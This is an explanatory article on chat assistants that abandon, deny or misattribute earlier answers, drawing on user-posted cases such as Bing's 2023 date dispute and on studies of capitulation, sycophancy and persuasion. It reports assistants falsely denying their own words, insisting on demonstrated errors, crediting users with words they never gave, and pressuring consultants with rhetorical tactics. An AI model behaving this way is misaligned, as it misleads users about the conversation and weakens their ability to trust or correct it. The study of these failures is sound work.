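# AI assistants that deny or rewrite what was said earlier in a conversation

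## What counts as an assistant denying or rewriting what was said?

A chat assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers messages in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of the text it receives. An assistant may give one answer, later give a different one, and then misreport what came before, e.g. by stating that it never gave the first answer or that the answer came from the user. Users have complained of this since late 2022, and many call it gaslighting. Their complaints cover several behaviours, which affect users in different ways. Telling these behaviours apart takes some knowledge of how a conversation with an assistant works.

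### Turns, transcript and context

A conversation consists of turns, each a single message from the user or the assistant. The transcript is the record of those turns that the user sees on screen. The model instead works from the context, which is the text it receives when it writes a reply.

The two can differ because the model keeps no memory from one reply to the next. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for software developers, describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless". For a second turn, the software sends the model the first question and answer along with the new question, and what it sends grows longer with every turn. Labels mark each message as the user's or the assistant's. In one of the guide's examples, a knock-knock joke, the developer types the assistant's line by hand and the model continues from there. The model therefore has access to its earlier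 answers only as labelled text, and it may not have written everything labelled as the assistant's.

In a short conversation, the context normally contains the whole transcript, along with material the user may never see, such as the operator's standing instructions. Its maximum size, the context window, is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to a "working memory" and notes that chat applications can discard the oldest text first as it fills. Another method, described in Anthropic's *Compaction*, is for the server to summarise the conversation so far and drop the messages that preceded the summary from later requests. Neither method changes the user's copy. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, the application keeps the full history while the server edits what reaches the model.

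After a very long exchange, the user and the model may be working from different records, but context windows are large. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text and lists a window of a million tokens for the newest models. It also says Claude can still consult the full chat history after summarising part of it. If a user and the model disagree about what was said ten turns into a chat about a form, the cause is unlikely to be that earlier text no longer fits.

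The transcript is the right standard for judging what an assistant reports about a conversation, because users can read it but cannot inspect the context. If an early message has dropped out of the context, the reply "I never wrote that" is still false. The assistant could accurately say that the earlier message is no longer available.

### One form, two dates

Suppose a user asks an assistant when a benefits form is due, and the assistant says 31 March. Several turns later, in a reply about which documents to enclose, it gives the date as 14 March. The second date is correct. The user objects, "But you told me 31 March." The objection accurately reports what the assistant said earlier, but it isn't evidence about when the form is due.

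In an *acknowledged correction*, the assistant changes its answer, states what it said earlier, and says that the earlier answer was wrong. In this case, it would say, "Yes, I told you 31 March earlier, and that was a mistake. The form is due on 14 March." The user learns the right date and that they remembered the conversation correctly.

An *unmarked reversal* is a changed answer given without acknowledging the change. The assistant made one when it switched to 14 March in a reply about documents. It continues the reversal if it now ignores the user's objection and says, "The form is due on 14 March, so it would be best to post it this week." The advice is sound, but a user who doesn't scroll up to check may wonder whether they misread the first message.

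*Capitulation* means giving up a correct answer because the user objects, without new evidence. For example, the assistant might reply, "You're right, and I apologise for the confusion. The deadline is 31 March." This is perhaps the most courteous of the five replies, but the user could lose the benefit because of it.

*Denial* takes two forms. The assistant may falsely state that it did not say or do something: "I didn't give you 31 March. I have given 14 March throughout." It may also insist that a demonstrated error was not an error, often by reinterpreting its earlier words: "When I wrote 31 March I was referring to the end of the month in which forms are due, so my answer was correct." The second form is harder to catch because scrolling up confirms that the words are there but doesn't settle what they meant.

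*Misattribution* credits the user with words, instructions or views that were not theirs. For example, an assistant might say, "The date of 31 March came from you. I was working from the deadline you mentioned," when the user gave no deadline. Misattribution need not sound like an accusation. In *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue*, Bensen (2026) invents an example in which a user absolutely does not want to go back to a project's specifications, and the assistant cheerfully agrees that the user wants to dig into them again. Bensen calls this "utterance effacement", and uses "genitive dissociation" for cases in which a model loses track of its own authorship. The paper's real cases come from Bensen's own working sessions, and Bensen alone coded the results, so the paper is more useful for distinguishing these behaviours than for estimating how common they are.

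One reply can combine several of these behaviours. "You must have misread me, since you brought up 31 March yourself" is both a denial and a misattribution. An apology doesn't show whether a reply is a correction or a denial, because "I'm sorry if my earlier message was unclear" can introduce either. A reader can recognise an unmarked reversal, a misattribution or a flat denial from the transcript alone. Recognising capitulation also requires knowing the real deadline, because if the form had been due on 31 March, the same apologetic reply would have left the user with the right date.

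The user here is attempting what linguists who study conversation call "repair", the practices speakers use to deal with trouble in talk. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) divides repair into three parts: a trouble source, an initiation that signals the problem, and a completion that resolves it. The conflict between the two dates is the trouble source, and the user's objection is the initiation. Only the acknowledged correction completes the repair, since capitulation looks like a completion but leaves the user with the wrong date.

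### Errors, sycophancy and justified changes

Unlike ordinary factual errors, which are about the world, denial and misattribution misrepresent the conversation. The first answer, 31 March, was an ordinary factual error. If the assistant had repeated it every time the user asked, the user would have missed the deadline, but the assistant would not have reversed or denied anything. An assistant can also misrepresent the conversation while getting the fact right, as in the sample denial above, which gives the correct deadline but a false account of what was said earlier.

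Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate. It overlaps with capitulation, but it does not require an earlier answer. If a user opens with "the form is due on 31 March, isn't it?", the model may agree in its first reply, even if the date is wrong. Denial and misattribution contradict the user, so sycophancy does not describe them well.

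Even capitulation should not be defined as requiring a wish to please. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, took multiple-choice questions that four leading commercial models had answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models adopted the wrong option far more often when the claim came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user. The user's claim also had a similar effect whether the models were told that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. This suggests that models give too much weight to unsupported assertions in general, and that the user's approval may have little to do with it.

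An assistant is sometimes right to change its answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a capitulation with a justified change. In the capitulation, a model correctly identifies Brendan Canty as a musician, then switches to "poet" when the user asks whether it is sure. In the justified change, a model attributes a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky, then switches to Max Bruch when the user supplies a reference note about Bruch's concerto. The second reply is also an unmarked reversal, because it gives only Bruch's name and doesn't mention Tchaikovsky, so a change can be supported by evidence and still go unacknowledged.

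Shapira and colleagues add that whether a change was warranted depends on the support available at the time, not on the eventual truth. If the user pastes in a letter from the benefits office that gives 31 March, the assistant has good reason to change its answer, even if the letter later proves to be out of date. A user whose bare insistence moves the assistant from a wrong date to the right one has only been lucky. Capitulation as defined above covers only the loss of a correct answer, so it excludes this case, although the assistant's weakness is presumably the same.

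None of the five definitions assumes intent. They depend on how a reply compares with the transcript and, in the case of capitulation, with the facts and the evidence offered. Calling a reply a "denial" here does not imply that the model remembers the truth and hides it. If a model gave a date and later generates "I never gave that date", the reply is a denial whether or not the earlier message is still in its context.

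### The first widely discussed cases

On 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user who worked on AI safety posted a transcript of a conversation that began with a request for a good drink with beets in it. ChatGPT suggested a beet margarita, then a non-alcoholic version with orange juice instead of tequila, and said the two were similarly sweet. When the user asked whether tequila is sweet, ChatGPT answered that people do not usually think so. Questioned further, it claimed that tequila has a relatively high sugar content. The user pointed out that tequila has no sugar, and ChatGPT agreed, then repeated the claim about sugar content in the same message. When the user quoted the claim back, ChatGPT apologised in case it had been unclear and replied that it "was not suggesting that tequila contains sugar". This is the second form of denial, in which the assistant accepts its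 earlier words but changes their meaning. The user described the behaviour as gaslighting and said that disputing some of the false claims had taken several minutes of internet research.

The second case made the subject famous. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a new version of its Bing search engine, with a built-in chat assistant, to a wider audience. A Reddit user asked the assistant where the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. The programmer and blogger Willison (2023) reproduced much of the exchange in *Bing*. Bing replied that the film was not out yet because its release date was 16 December 2022, but when the user asked for the current date, it gave 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out the contradiction, Bing withdrew the correct date and said it had "meant to say today is February 12, 2022". This reply looks like an acknowledged correction, but it replaces a true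 statement with a false one. Bing then kept insisting that the year was 2022. It suggested that the user's phone, which showed 2023, might have a virus, complained that the user had "not been a good user", and asked for an admission of error. The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* points out that the assistant gave the correct date when users asked for it directly.

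The evidence for the Bing exchange consists of screenshots. Willison thought a hoax unlikely, because the replies resembled others that had begun to surface and the poster's history looked genuine. Microsoft's response also suggests that the exchange was real. *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) quotes a spokesperson who had seen the replies and said the company expected mistakes during a preview period. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, pointed to an earlier complaint about Bing. In a Microsoft forum thread from 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's release, a user in India objected to the rudeness of a previous Bing chat mode.

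Users introduced the word "gaslighting" to the discussion. The user who posted the ChatGPT transcript used it, as did Jon Uleis, whose Twitter post of 13 February 2023 spread the Bing screenshots and said that the bot "gaslights" a user about the year. Willison used the word in a heading of a post that had drawn more than a million visitors by 24 February, according to *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (Willison, 2023). The word was still in use in September 2026, when Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User*, applied it to a viral video in which ChatGPT miscounts the letter e in a word and then insists it is right.

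In research on abusive relationships, "gaslighting" means manipulation that undermines a person's trust in their own memory, perception or judgement. Everyday use is looser and covers more than the five behaviours. In *I'm an AI expert, so how did I get gaslit by ChatGPT?*, Liu, the founder of an AI company, recalls asking ChatGPT to lightly copyedit an email about a meeting with a teacher. It rewrote the email so thoroughly that Liu and his wife began to doubt their memory of the meeting. They doubted an event outside the chat, and ChatGPT had not misreported any earlier turn. Some machine-learning researchers reverse the roles, so that the user gaslights the model and the model changes its answer. *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* (2026) uses "gaslighting" for prompts that press a model to retract a correct judgement.

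## How often do assistants abandon or contradict their earlier answers?

The ChatGPT and Bing exchanges of 2022 and 2023 became famous because users posted them, so they are poor evidence of how common such behaviour is. To measure it, researchers ask a model questions with known answers, then object, repeat a false claim or make further requests, and count how many of the later replies are wrong. The rates vary widely between models and between tests. In one test from February 2026, models abandoned between 1% and 71% of their correct answers after a single short challenge.

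### False claims repeated in one conversation

In a *Scientific Reports* paper, Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona repeated false statements to seven models during long conversations and recorded whether the models affirmed them. Kelley reports in *Study*, the university's news release about the paper, that GPT-3.5 was the most prone to affirm the false statements and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven did worse on obscure topics.

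Some models went beyond affirming a falsehood and reversed themselves, alternately accepting and rejecting the same statement as the conversation went on. The researchers called this pattern "reverberation". Senior author Marvin Slepian warned that someone relying on such a model for a critical decision might act or not depending on when they asked.

Four of the seven models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) corrected every error when the researchers gave them a second chance. The researchers also ranked DeepSeek-R1 as the easiest to persuade, but that result is weaker because the model often answered sarcastically and they could not reliably interpret those answers. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-3.5 powered ChatGPT at its launch.

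### "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!"

In a more ordinary situation, the user doubts an answer once. Early models differed sharply in how they responded. *Comparing ChatGPT and GPT-4 performance in USMLE soft skill assessments* (2023) tested both models on 80 questions of the kind that US medical students face in their licensing exam. When asked "are you sure?", ChatGPT changed 66 of its 80 answers, including 40 of the 50 that were correct. GPT-4 changed none of its answers.

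Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, ran a similar test on newer models. They took 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, let each model answer, and then followed the same answer separately with "Are you sure?" and with "You are wrong!". Neither challenge contains any new information about the question. The researchers marked the answers by hand without knowing which model had written them. They counted how many correct answers each model lost and how many wrong ones it put right:

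| Model | Correct at first (of 200) | "Are you sure?": lost | "Are you sure?": put right | "You are wrong!": lost | "You are wrong!": put right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

GPT-5.2 abandoned 54% of its correct answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 23% when told "You are wrong!" Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, abandoning 7% after the question and 71% after the contradiction. The losses after "You are wrong!" are strictly capitulations. GPT-5.2's result is the stranger of the two because "Are you sure?" is hardly an objection.

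Some of these changes may not have been caused by pressure, because a model can answer a hard question differently on a second attempt. The test had no neutral follow-up, such as "please answer again", to measure how often this happens. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the largest losses, because the same model, starting from the same answers, lost far fewer of them under the other challenge.

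Overall accuracy can hide most of the changes in an assistant's answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 131 correct answers before "Are you sure?" and 132 after it, but 19 answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure* tested assistants on 237 exam questions with three rounds of challenges. One assistant, Sider Fusion, lost 27 correct answers and corrected 25 wrong ones, so its total fell by only two. Gemini 2.0 Pro lost 43 and corrected 10. All four assistants in that test changed between 32% and 36% of their answers in the first round.

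Saadat and Nemzer's summary score has the same weakness. It gives one point for each correct answer, before and after the challenge, and rescales the total to 0–100. A model therefore gets the same score for changing a correct answer to a wrong one as for correcting a wrong answer. The score is the average of the model's accuracy before and after the challenge. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 45 under "You are wrong!" is the midpoint between 65.5% and 24.5%. The counts in the table are more informative.

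In a third version of the follow-up, the researchers asked each model how confident it was, on a scale from 1 to 100. They scored each model by averaging these numbers, counting them as positive when the answer was correct and negative when it was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro scored +69.0, GPT-5.2 +42.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5 +39.4 and Llama 4 Scout −8.9. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had clearly positive scores but still abandoned more than half of their correct answers under one of the two challenges. A user who asks an assistant how confident it is would therefore learn little about whether it will keep its answer when challenged.

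### Pressure over several turns

University College London and UNESCO, the United Nations' education and science agency, presented the report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models in stages. They began by just disagreeing, and later claimed to be experts or presented made-up evidence. None of the 15 models held out, and a few endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Heath (2026) reports in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that the accuracy of the models' climate information fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users disagreed.

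Of the answers that changed in the report, roughly eight in ten did so at the first sign of disagreement. This figure doesn't measure how often answers changed overall. A model that changes its answer after seeing fabricated evidence has arguably been misled, since the user has supplied something that looks like a reason. Most of the changes came before the user presented any such evidence, so they were plain capitulations.

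Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, applied more pressure to nine reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The models answered factual questions on 39 subjects, each with four options. Whenever a model's first answer was correct, the researchers sent eight challenges in random order, including "Are you sure?", an insult, an appeal to what most people think, a claim to be an expert, and a suggestion of a specific wrong answer.

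Models varied widely in how often they abandoned a correct answer. Claude-4.5 answered 664 questions correctly at first, then gave a wrong answer at some point in 347 of those conversations, or 52%. The share was 40% for DeepSeek-R1, between 13% and 20% for GPT-5.2, Grok-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-3, and 7% or less for Grok-3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B. For every model, the most common pattern was to give at least two wrong replies in a row and then return to the right answer. Claude-4.5 switched between right and wrong answers at least three times in 94 conversations, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 59.

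Because the order was random, Li and colleagues could compare the challenges. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective challenge against every model, and claiming to be an expert was the least effective overall. This seems to conflict with Shapira and colleagues' finding that an apparently credible source moves models more than a user does, but the expert in this test only says that the answer is wrong and never proposes another. A concrete alternative may matter more than who is objecting.

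Li and colleagues also observe that several models were more accurate under challenge than at first (98.9% compared with 82.6% for GPT-5.1). They suggest that the models used the extra turns to recover from errors, but this is doubtful because the researchers challenged only answers that were initially correct. The higher figure therefore appears to exclude questions the model had already got wrong.

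### A score that weights early failures

To summarise each conversation in one number, Li and colleagues used a measure from earlier work, Position-Weighted Consistency. Its formula is

PWC = s₀ + s₁γ + s₂γ² + … + sₙ₋₁γⁿ⁻¹

where n is the number of replies. Each s is 1 if the reply in that position is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The Greek letter γ (gamma) stands for a number between 0 and ½, so every reply counts for less than the one before it.

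For example, two assistants might each give five replies about the benefits form whose true deadline is 14 March. If γ is set to 0.4 for illustration, the five weights are 1, 0.4, 0.16, 0.064 and 0.0256. An assistant that is right every time scores their sum, 1.6496.

The first assistant says 14 March, switches to 31 March at the first objection, and returns to 14 March for the remaining three replies. It scores 1 + 0 + 0.16 + 0.064 + 0.0256 = 1.2496. The second assistant says 14 March twice, then switches to 31 March and never goes back. It scores 1 + 0.4 = 1.4.

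The second assistant scores higher, although it was right in only two of its five replies, against the first assistant's four, and left the user with the wrong date. This is unavoidable because γ must be below ½, which makes each weight larger than all the later weights combined, so later accuracy can never make up for an earlier error. Among conversations that go wrong at the same point, the score rewards quicker recovery. If the first assistant had taken one more turn to return to 14 March, its score would have fallen to 1.0896.

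Position-Weighted Consistency therefore mainly measures how long a model lasts before its first failure. The nine reasoning models scored between 1.67 and 1.80, against 1.69 for GPT-4o, an older model without extended reasoning. Eight of the nine beat GPT-4o by modest but statistically significant margins of 0.12 to 0.40 standard deviations, and Claude-4.5 did not. The number of conversations that end on a wrong answer would be more useful to someone who acts on the last thing an assistant tells them.

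### Suggestions in a medical conversation

People also cast doubt on an assistant's answer without disputing it, e.g. by asking whether their symptoms might be something else. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of this situation called "stick-or-switch". Its multiple-choice questions came from two sets of medical exam questions and a set of difficult cases published in the American Medical Association's journals.

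The model first chooses between the correct answer and one wrong answer. If it chooses correctly, the next turn introduces another wrong answer, and the model must stick to its choice or switch. The conversation ends when the model switches or when the wrong answers run out. The model receives no new facts about the patient during the conversation. For comparison, the researchers also showed each model all the options at once.

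Choosing between two options was easier than choosing among all of them. But when the wrong answers arrived one at a time, most models ended up less accurate than when they saw the whole list at once. This happened to 14 of the 17 models on one exam set and on the journal cases, and to 16 of the 17 on the other exam set. Guo and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "conversation tax".

Part of the tax arises because the chance of switching compounds over repeated suggestions. A model with a 10% chance of switching at each of three suggestions will keep its answer through all three only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The scoring also ignores recoveries, because a single switch ends the conversation. But the tax would be zero for a model that applied the same judgement every time, since it would have rejected each new option in the full list.

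The researchers then removed the correct answer, so that models should choose "none of the above" and stick to it. Models were much worse at this, with an average fall of 32.4 percentage points on one exam set, compared with 16.4 when they defended a correct diagnosis. GPT-5.2 lost only 2.3 points when defending the right answer to the journal cases, but 29.5 when defending "none of the above". An assistant that sticks to a correct diagnosis may therefore still abandon a justified refusal to give one.

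In a shorter version of the test, the researchers made the second suggestion either the correct answer or another wrong one. Models switched from "none of the above" to the correct answer and to the wrong one at nearly the same rates, which reached 50%. Guo and colleagues call this "blind switching". Switching would be reasonable if models did so mainly when the suggestion was correct.

### Why the rates disagree

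GPT-5.2's results varied widely across three of these tests. It gave up 54% of its correct answers after one "Are you sure?" in Saadat and Nemzer's test, wavered in 13% of conversations under eight challenges in Li and colleagues' test, and lost 2.3 points on the medical journal cases. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap. Saadat and Nemzer used problems that a model has to work out, and reworking a long calculation offers more chances to go wrong than picking one of four options. The tests may also have differed in how much reasoning the model did before each reply.

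Rankings of companies also vary between studies. Claude models were the most easily swayed in the test by Li and colleagues, and also when Saadat and Nemzer flatly contradicted the models' answers. But an earlier Claude model was the least likely to affirm false statements in the Arizona study, and a Claude model also did best in an audit described in RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*.

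In that audit, researchers asked models to generate true and false statements about 1,000 popular films and 1,000 popular novels, then to verify those statements, and then to respond again after a nudge from the user. No model could always tell the true statements it had written from the false ones. After a nudge, agreement with a false claim rose by 28 percent, according to RIT. The models were contradicting their own work, so a lack of relevant knowledge doesn't explain the change.

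The newest models named in these studies, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025, and their developers have since released successors. The older results give no reason to assume steady progress. In 2023, GPT-4 kept all 72 of its correct answers, while GPT-5.2 abandoned more than half of its correct answers in response to the same three words, though the questions were of a different kind.

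### Contradictions without any challenge

An assistant can also contradict itself when the user has not questioned anything, as when the date on the benefits form changed in a reply about documents. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) looked for such contradictions in planning tasks. For example, a scheduling assistant might confirm that Bob is not on Tuesday and later put him on Tuesday.

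The benchmark, DRIFT-Bench, contains 816 test problems about timetables, seating plans and logic puzzles. Each problem runs for four to ten turns. Every turn adds one to three requirements, and the model must produce an arrangement that satisfies all of them so far. Software keeps a running list of the requirements, which Kawada calls the ledger. A program for solving logic problems then checks whether any arrangement could satisfy the ledger and whether the model's arrangement does. If no arrangement could, the system has contradicted itself. If one could but the model's arrangement violates the ledger, Kawada counts the error as drift.

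Kawada tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The largest, gpt-oss-120b, was right 93% of the time at the first turn and 40% at the tenth. Showing the models their detected errors and letting them try again beat the next best method by 1.8 to 15 percentage points. Of the errors that remained, 98 to 100% were drift, meaning that the models' answers broke requirements that were still on the list and still compatible with one another.

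The experiment's design does not establish Kawada's conclusion that the models "forget" their commitments. Every problem has a valid solution at every turn, so the ledger can become contradictory only if the system records a requirement wrongly. Nearly all other bad arrangements will count as drift, even when the model has kept track of every requirement but failed to solve the puzzle. The puzzles also get harder, and by the last turn an average of more than eleven requirements apply. The fall from 93% to 40% therefore reflects both lost commitments and the difficulty of the puzzles, in unknown proportions.

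A separate benchmark with almost the same name, DRIFTBENCH, is designed to distinguish violating a requirement from forgetting it. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), a model develops a proposal over six turns under fixed requirements. In one condition the user only says "Continue", and in another the user presses for changes, such as making the idea more novel. The model must also restate the requirements. A run counts as "knows-but-violates" if the model restates them with at least 80% accuracy but its final proposal stretches or breaks one. If an assistant can already restate what it agreed to earlier, a user's reminder may not be enough to make it comply.

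### Whether the assistant admits the change

Almost all of these studies score the answer and ignore what the assistant wrote about changing it. When an assistant replaces a wrong answer with the right one, Saadat and Nemzer record the same result whether or not it acknowledges the change. Li and colleagues record whether each reply in a sequence was right, and Guo and colleagues record which option the model chose. DRIFT-Bench requires the model to reply in a fixed, machine-readable data format, so a sentence admitting a change would make the reply invalid.

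The published rates also cannot serve as an upper limit on unmarked reversals, because scoring answers only as right or wrong misses any change from one wrong answer to another. Such changes can be common. In the 2023 medical test, ChatGPT changed 26 of its 30 wrong answers after being asked "are you sure?", and 12 of the 26 new answers were also wrong. Saadat and Nemzer's table would not include those 12 changes, although a user would have seen the assistant reverse itself each time.

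The tests also challenge every answer they select, while users question only some of the answers they get. A figure such as 54% is the chance that an answer to one type of problem changes after a user questions it. To estimate how often this happens in everyday conversations, researchers would need to know how often users question correct answers and on what subjects. To count reversals that the assistant doesn't acknowledge, they would also have to compare the wording of each later reply with what the assistant wrote before.

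## When do assistants deny their own words or misreport the user's?

Few researchers have read assistants' replies on any scale to find out what they tell users about their conversations. Controlled studies have measured closely related behaviour, but not denial itself. The clearest cases of denial and misattribution are in transcripts, recordings and screenshots that users published, which show that the behaviour happens but not how often.

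### Wrong answers that survive a challenge

An assistant that denies its error must first stick to the wrong answer when the user questions it. In a study of repair presented at the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting in July 2026, Lachenmaier and colleagues measured how often models stick to wrong answers. They gave five models 2,511 solvable arithmetic word problems and 2,600 unsolvable ones. In one unsolvable problem, Faye puts minus six crayons in each of 16 rows, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered that she has minus 96 crayons.

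The researchers then continued each conversation in three separate ways. They asked "Are you sure?", or asked the same thing with the model's answer quoted in the question, or asked "Shouldn't it be 36?" They picked 36 because it was not the answer to any solvable problem. The models produced 76,665 replies to these follow-ups. On the solvable problems, the results across the three follow-ups were:

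| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers put right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 97–100% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 12–24% |
| Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 | 57–69% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 63–92% | at most 62% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 rarely changed their answers, right or wrong. That helps when the first answer is right, but most first answers to the unsolvable problems were wrong. GPT-4o kept 73–77% of those wrong answers and Phi-4 kept 77–92%. The DeepSeek imitation changed its answers more often, correcting about two-thirds of its wrong answers to solvable problems but giving up at least three in ten of its right ones. Mistral 7B's replies depended heavily on the user's wording. It kept 92% of its right answers when the user quoted the answer back, but only about 63% when the user just asked "Are you sure?" or suggested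 36.

Some of these figures are uncertain. Claude got only about 50 solvable problems wrong, so its 12–24% amounts to between six and twelve problems. The paper's appendix gives the DeepSeek imitation and Mistral 7B average accuracies of 37% and 40% on the solvable problems after the follow-ups. Both are too low to match the share of right answers kept, so one set of figures must be wrong.

The paper's title calls Claude a "second-guesser", which best fits its replies to the unsolvable problems. It answered 36 to those 1,127 times, more than any other model. It kept nearly all its right answers on the solvable problems, although the same model usually backed down when Saadat and Nemzer told it "You are wrong!" The repair study's follow-ups never contradict the model so directly, and the solvable problems were easy for it.

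Keeping a wrong answer after "Are you sure?" isn't yet denial, because the user hasn't demonstrated an error and the model may just make the same mistake twice. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) examines cases that ignorance doesn't explain well, measuring how often small open-weight models retracted wrong answers that they could identify as wrong in response to separate questions. Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26% on one set of questions and 15% on another, compared with 11% and 3% for Qwen 2.5 7B, and 13% and under 2% for OLMo 2 7B. When the models did retract an answer, it was wrong 77% to 99% of the time. The experiment shows that a model can fail to admit a mistake it is able to recognise, though these percentages may not apply to commercial assistants, which run on much larger models.

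Quoting the faulty sentence helps a model more than asking "Are you sure?" *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), a paper on repairing long conversations, cites earlier findings that models struggle to correct themselves unaided but can often fix an error once they know where it is. In the beet margarita exchange of 2022, the user quoted the sentence about tequila back to ChatGPT, which then reinterpreted what it had written, so a failure to locate the mistake doesn't convincingly explain that denial.

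Even with the transcript, it can be hard to decide whether a reply is a denial. When the models in the repair study gave a wrong answer to an unsolvable problem, they often remarked that something was off but answered anyway. The share of wrong answers with such a remark ranged from 42% for Phi-4 to 70% for Claude, though these are estimates from a classifier that was right about 75% of the time. If the user later complained about the answer, the assistant could truthfully reply that it had pointed out the problem, even though it had also given a number as its answer.

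### Consultants who pushed back

The most widely reported evidence that models argue for their mistakes comes from Boston Consulting Group. Steven Randazzo of Harvard, Kate Kellogg of MIT and four colleagues studied consultants who questioned GPT-4's output. In their working paper, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, they call the model's response "persuasion bombing".

Walsh reports a sample of 72 consultants in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an article from Kellogg's university. The consultants had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and categorised the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies under Aristotle's three kinds of appeal: credibility, logic and emotion.

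Walsh describes GPT-4 escalating in three stages. When the consultant challenged its recommendation, it first responded with more statistics and information in favour of it. If the consultant pressed on, it apologised, flattered the consultant and promised transparency, but didn't change the recommendation. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of tactics, including claims about its own credibility, more elaborate arguments and attempts to build rapport.

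Two of the tactics come close to the behaviours defined earlier. GPT-4 apologised for errors while presenting them as minor, which amounts to denial if the error undermined the recommendation. It also told a consultant that "it seems you did not provide any financial data". This was a fair complaint unless the consultant had pasted the data into the chat, in which case GPT-4 misreported the user's turn. Walsh lists it as a way of deflecting responsibility but doesn't say whether the data was there.

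The published accounts disagree about the size of the study. Stackpole's *Harvard Business Review* article, *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026), gives 244 consultants. The 72 may be a subset, since Walsh describes them as consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output. The number of prompts also suggests this, because 4,339 prompts would be about 60 for each of 72 people, which is a lot for one business case, but only 18 for each of 244. If so, about 70% of the consultants may never have challenged the model.

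Skills4Good AI's *is ai persuasion bombing you* makes a stronger claim, that the pattern held in all 132 validation attempts. This claim deserves little weight because Skills4Good AI sells courses on checking AI output, and the figure appears in neither Walsh nor Stackpole's abstract.

The study is valuable because its participants were professionals doing a realistic task, but it is weaker as evidence of denial. Many of the consultants' prompts asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its suggestions, and a model asked for justification will naturally give more arguments. The education writer Downes (2026) makes a similar objection and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If several brands were reasonable choices, GPT-4 could defend its recommendation at length without denying any error.

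Downes also points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023. It kept its answers in the medical licensing test from that year, and its successor, GPT-4o, was among the most stubborn models in the repair study. But the later GPT-5.2 often changed its answer when asked only "Are you sure?" Persuasion bombing may therefore describe one generation of OpenAI's models better than it describes assistants in general.

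### Three e's in "seventeen"

Landymore describes a simpler example of an assistant insisting on a demonstrated error. In a video from September 2026, a content creator known as Husk asked ChatGPT's Voice mode how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen". ChatGPT answered three, spelled the word aloud with all four e's, and repeated that there were three. Husk pointed out the contradiction several times. At one point ChatGPT said "Alright" and fell silent, but when Husk asked whether it now agreed, it replied, "No, it's still three."

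This is denial in the second sense, because ChatGPT's own spelling showed the error. ChatGPT did not misreport its earlier words, since its statement to Husk, "I said three e's", was true.

In the video, ChatGPT also said it was running on GPT-6, OpenAI's newest model at the time. An OpenAI employee replied to Husk that Voice was still running on an older model, GPT-Live-1. Voice can pass hard questions to a stronger model but had not done so here. Husk asked why a user's objection wouldn't trigger this, and the employee called it a "good point". The recording is good evidence of what one product did on one occasion, but it provides no evidence about GPT-6, which a user who relied on ChatGPT's description of itself would have blamed.

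### Approvals the user never gave

The best-known cases of an assistant crediting a message to the wrong speaker involve Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. This mistake matters more in a coding agent than in a chat, because the agent may act on the message.

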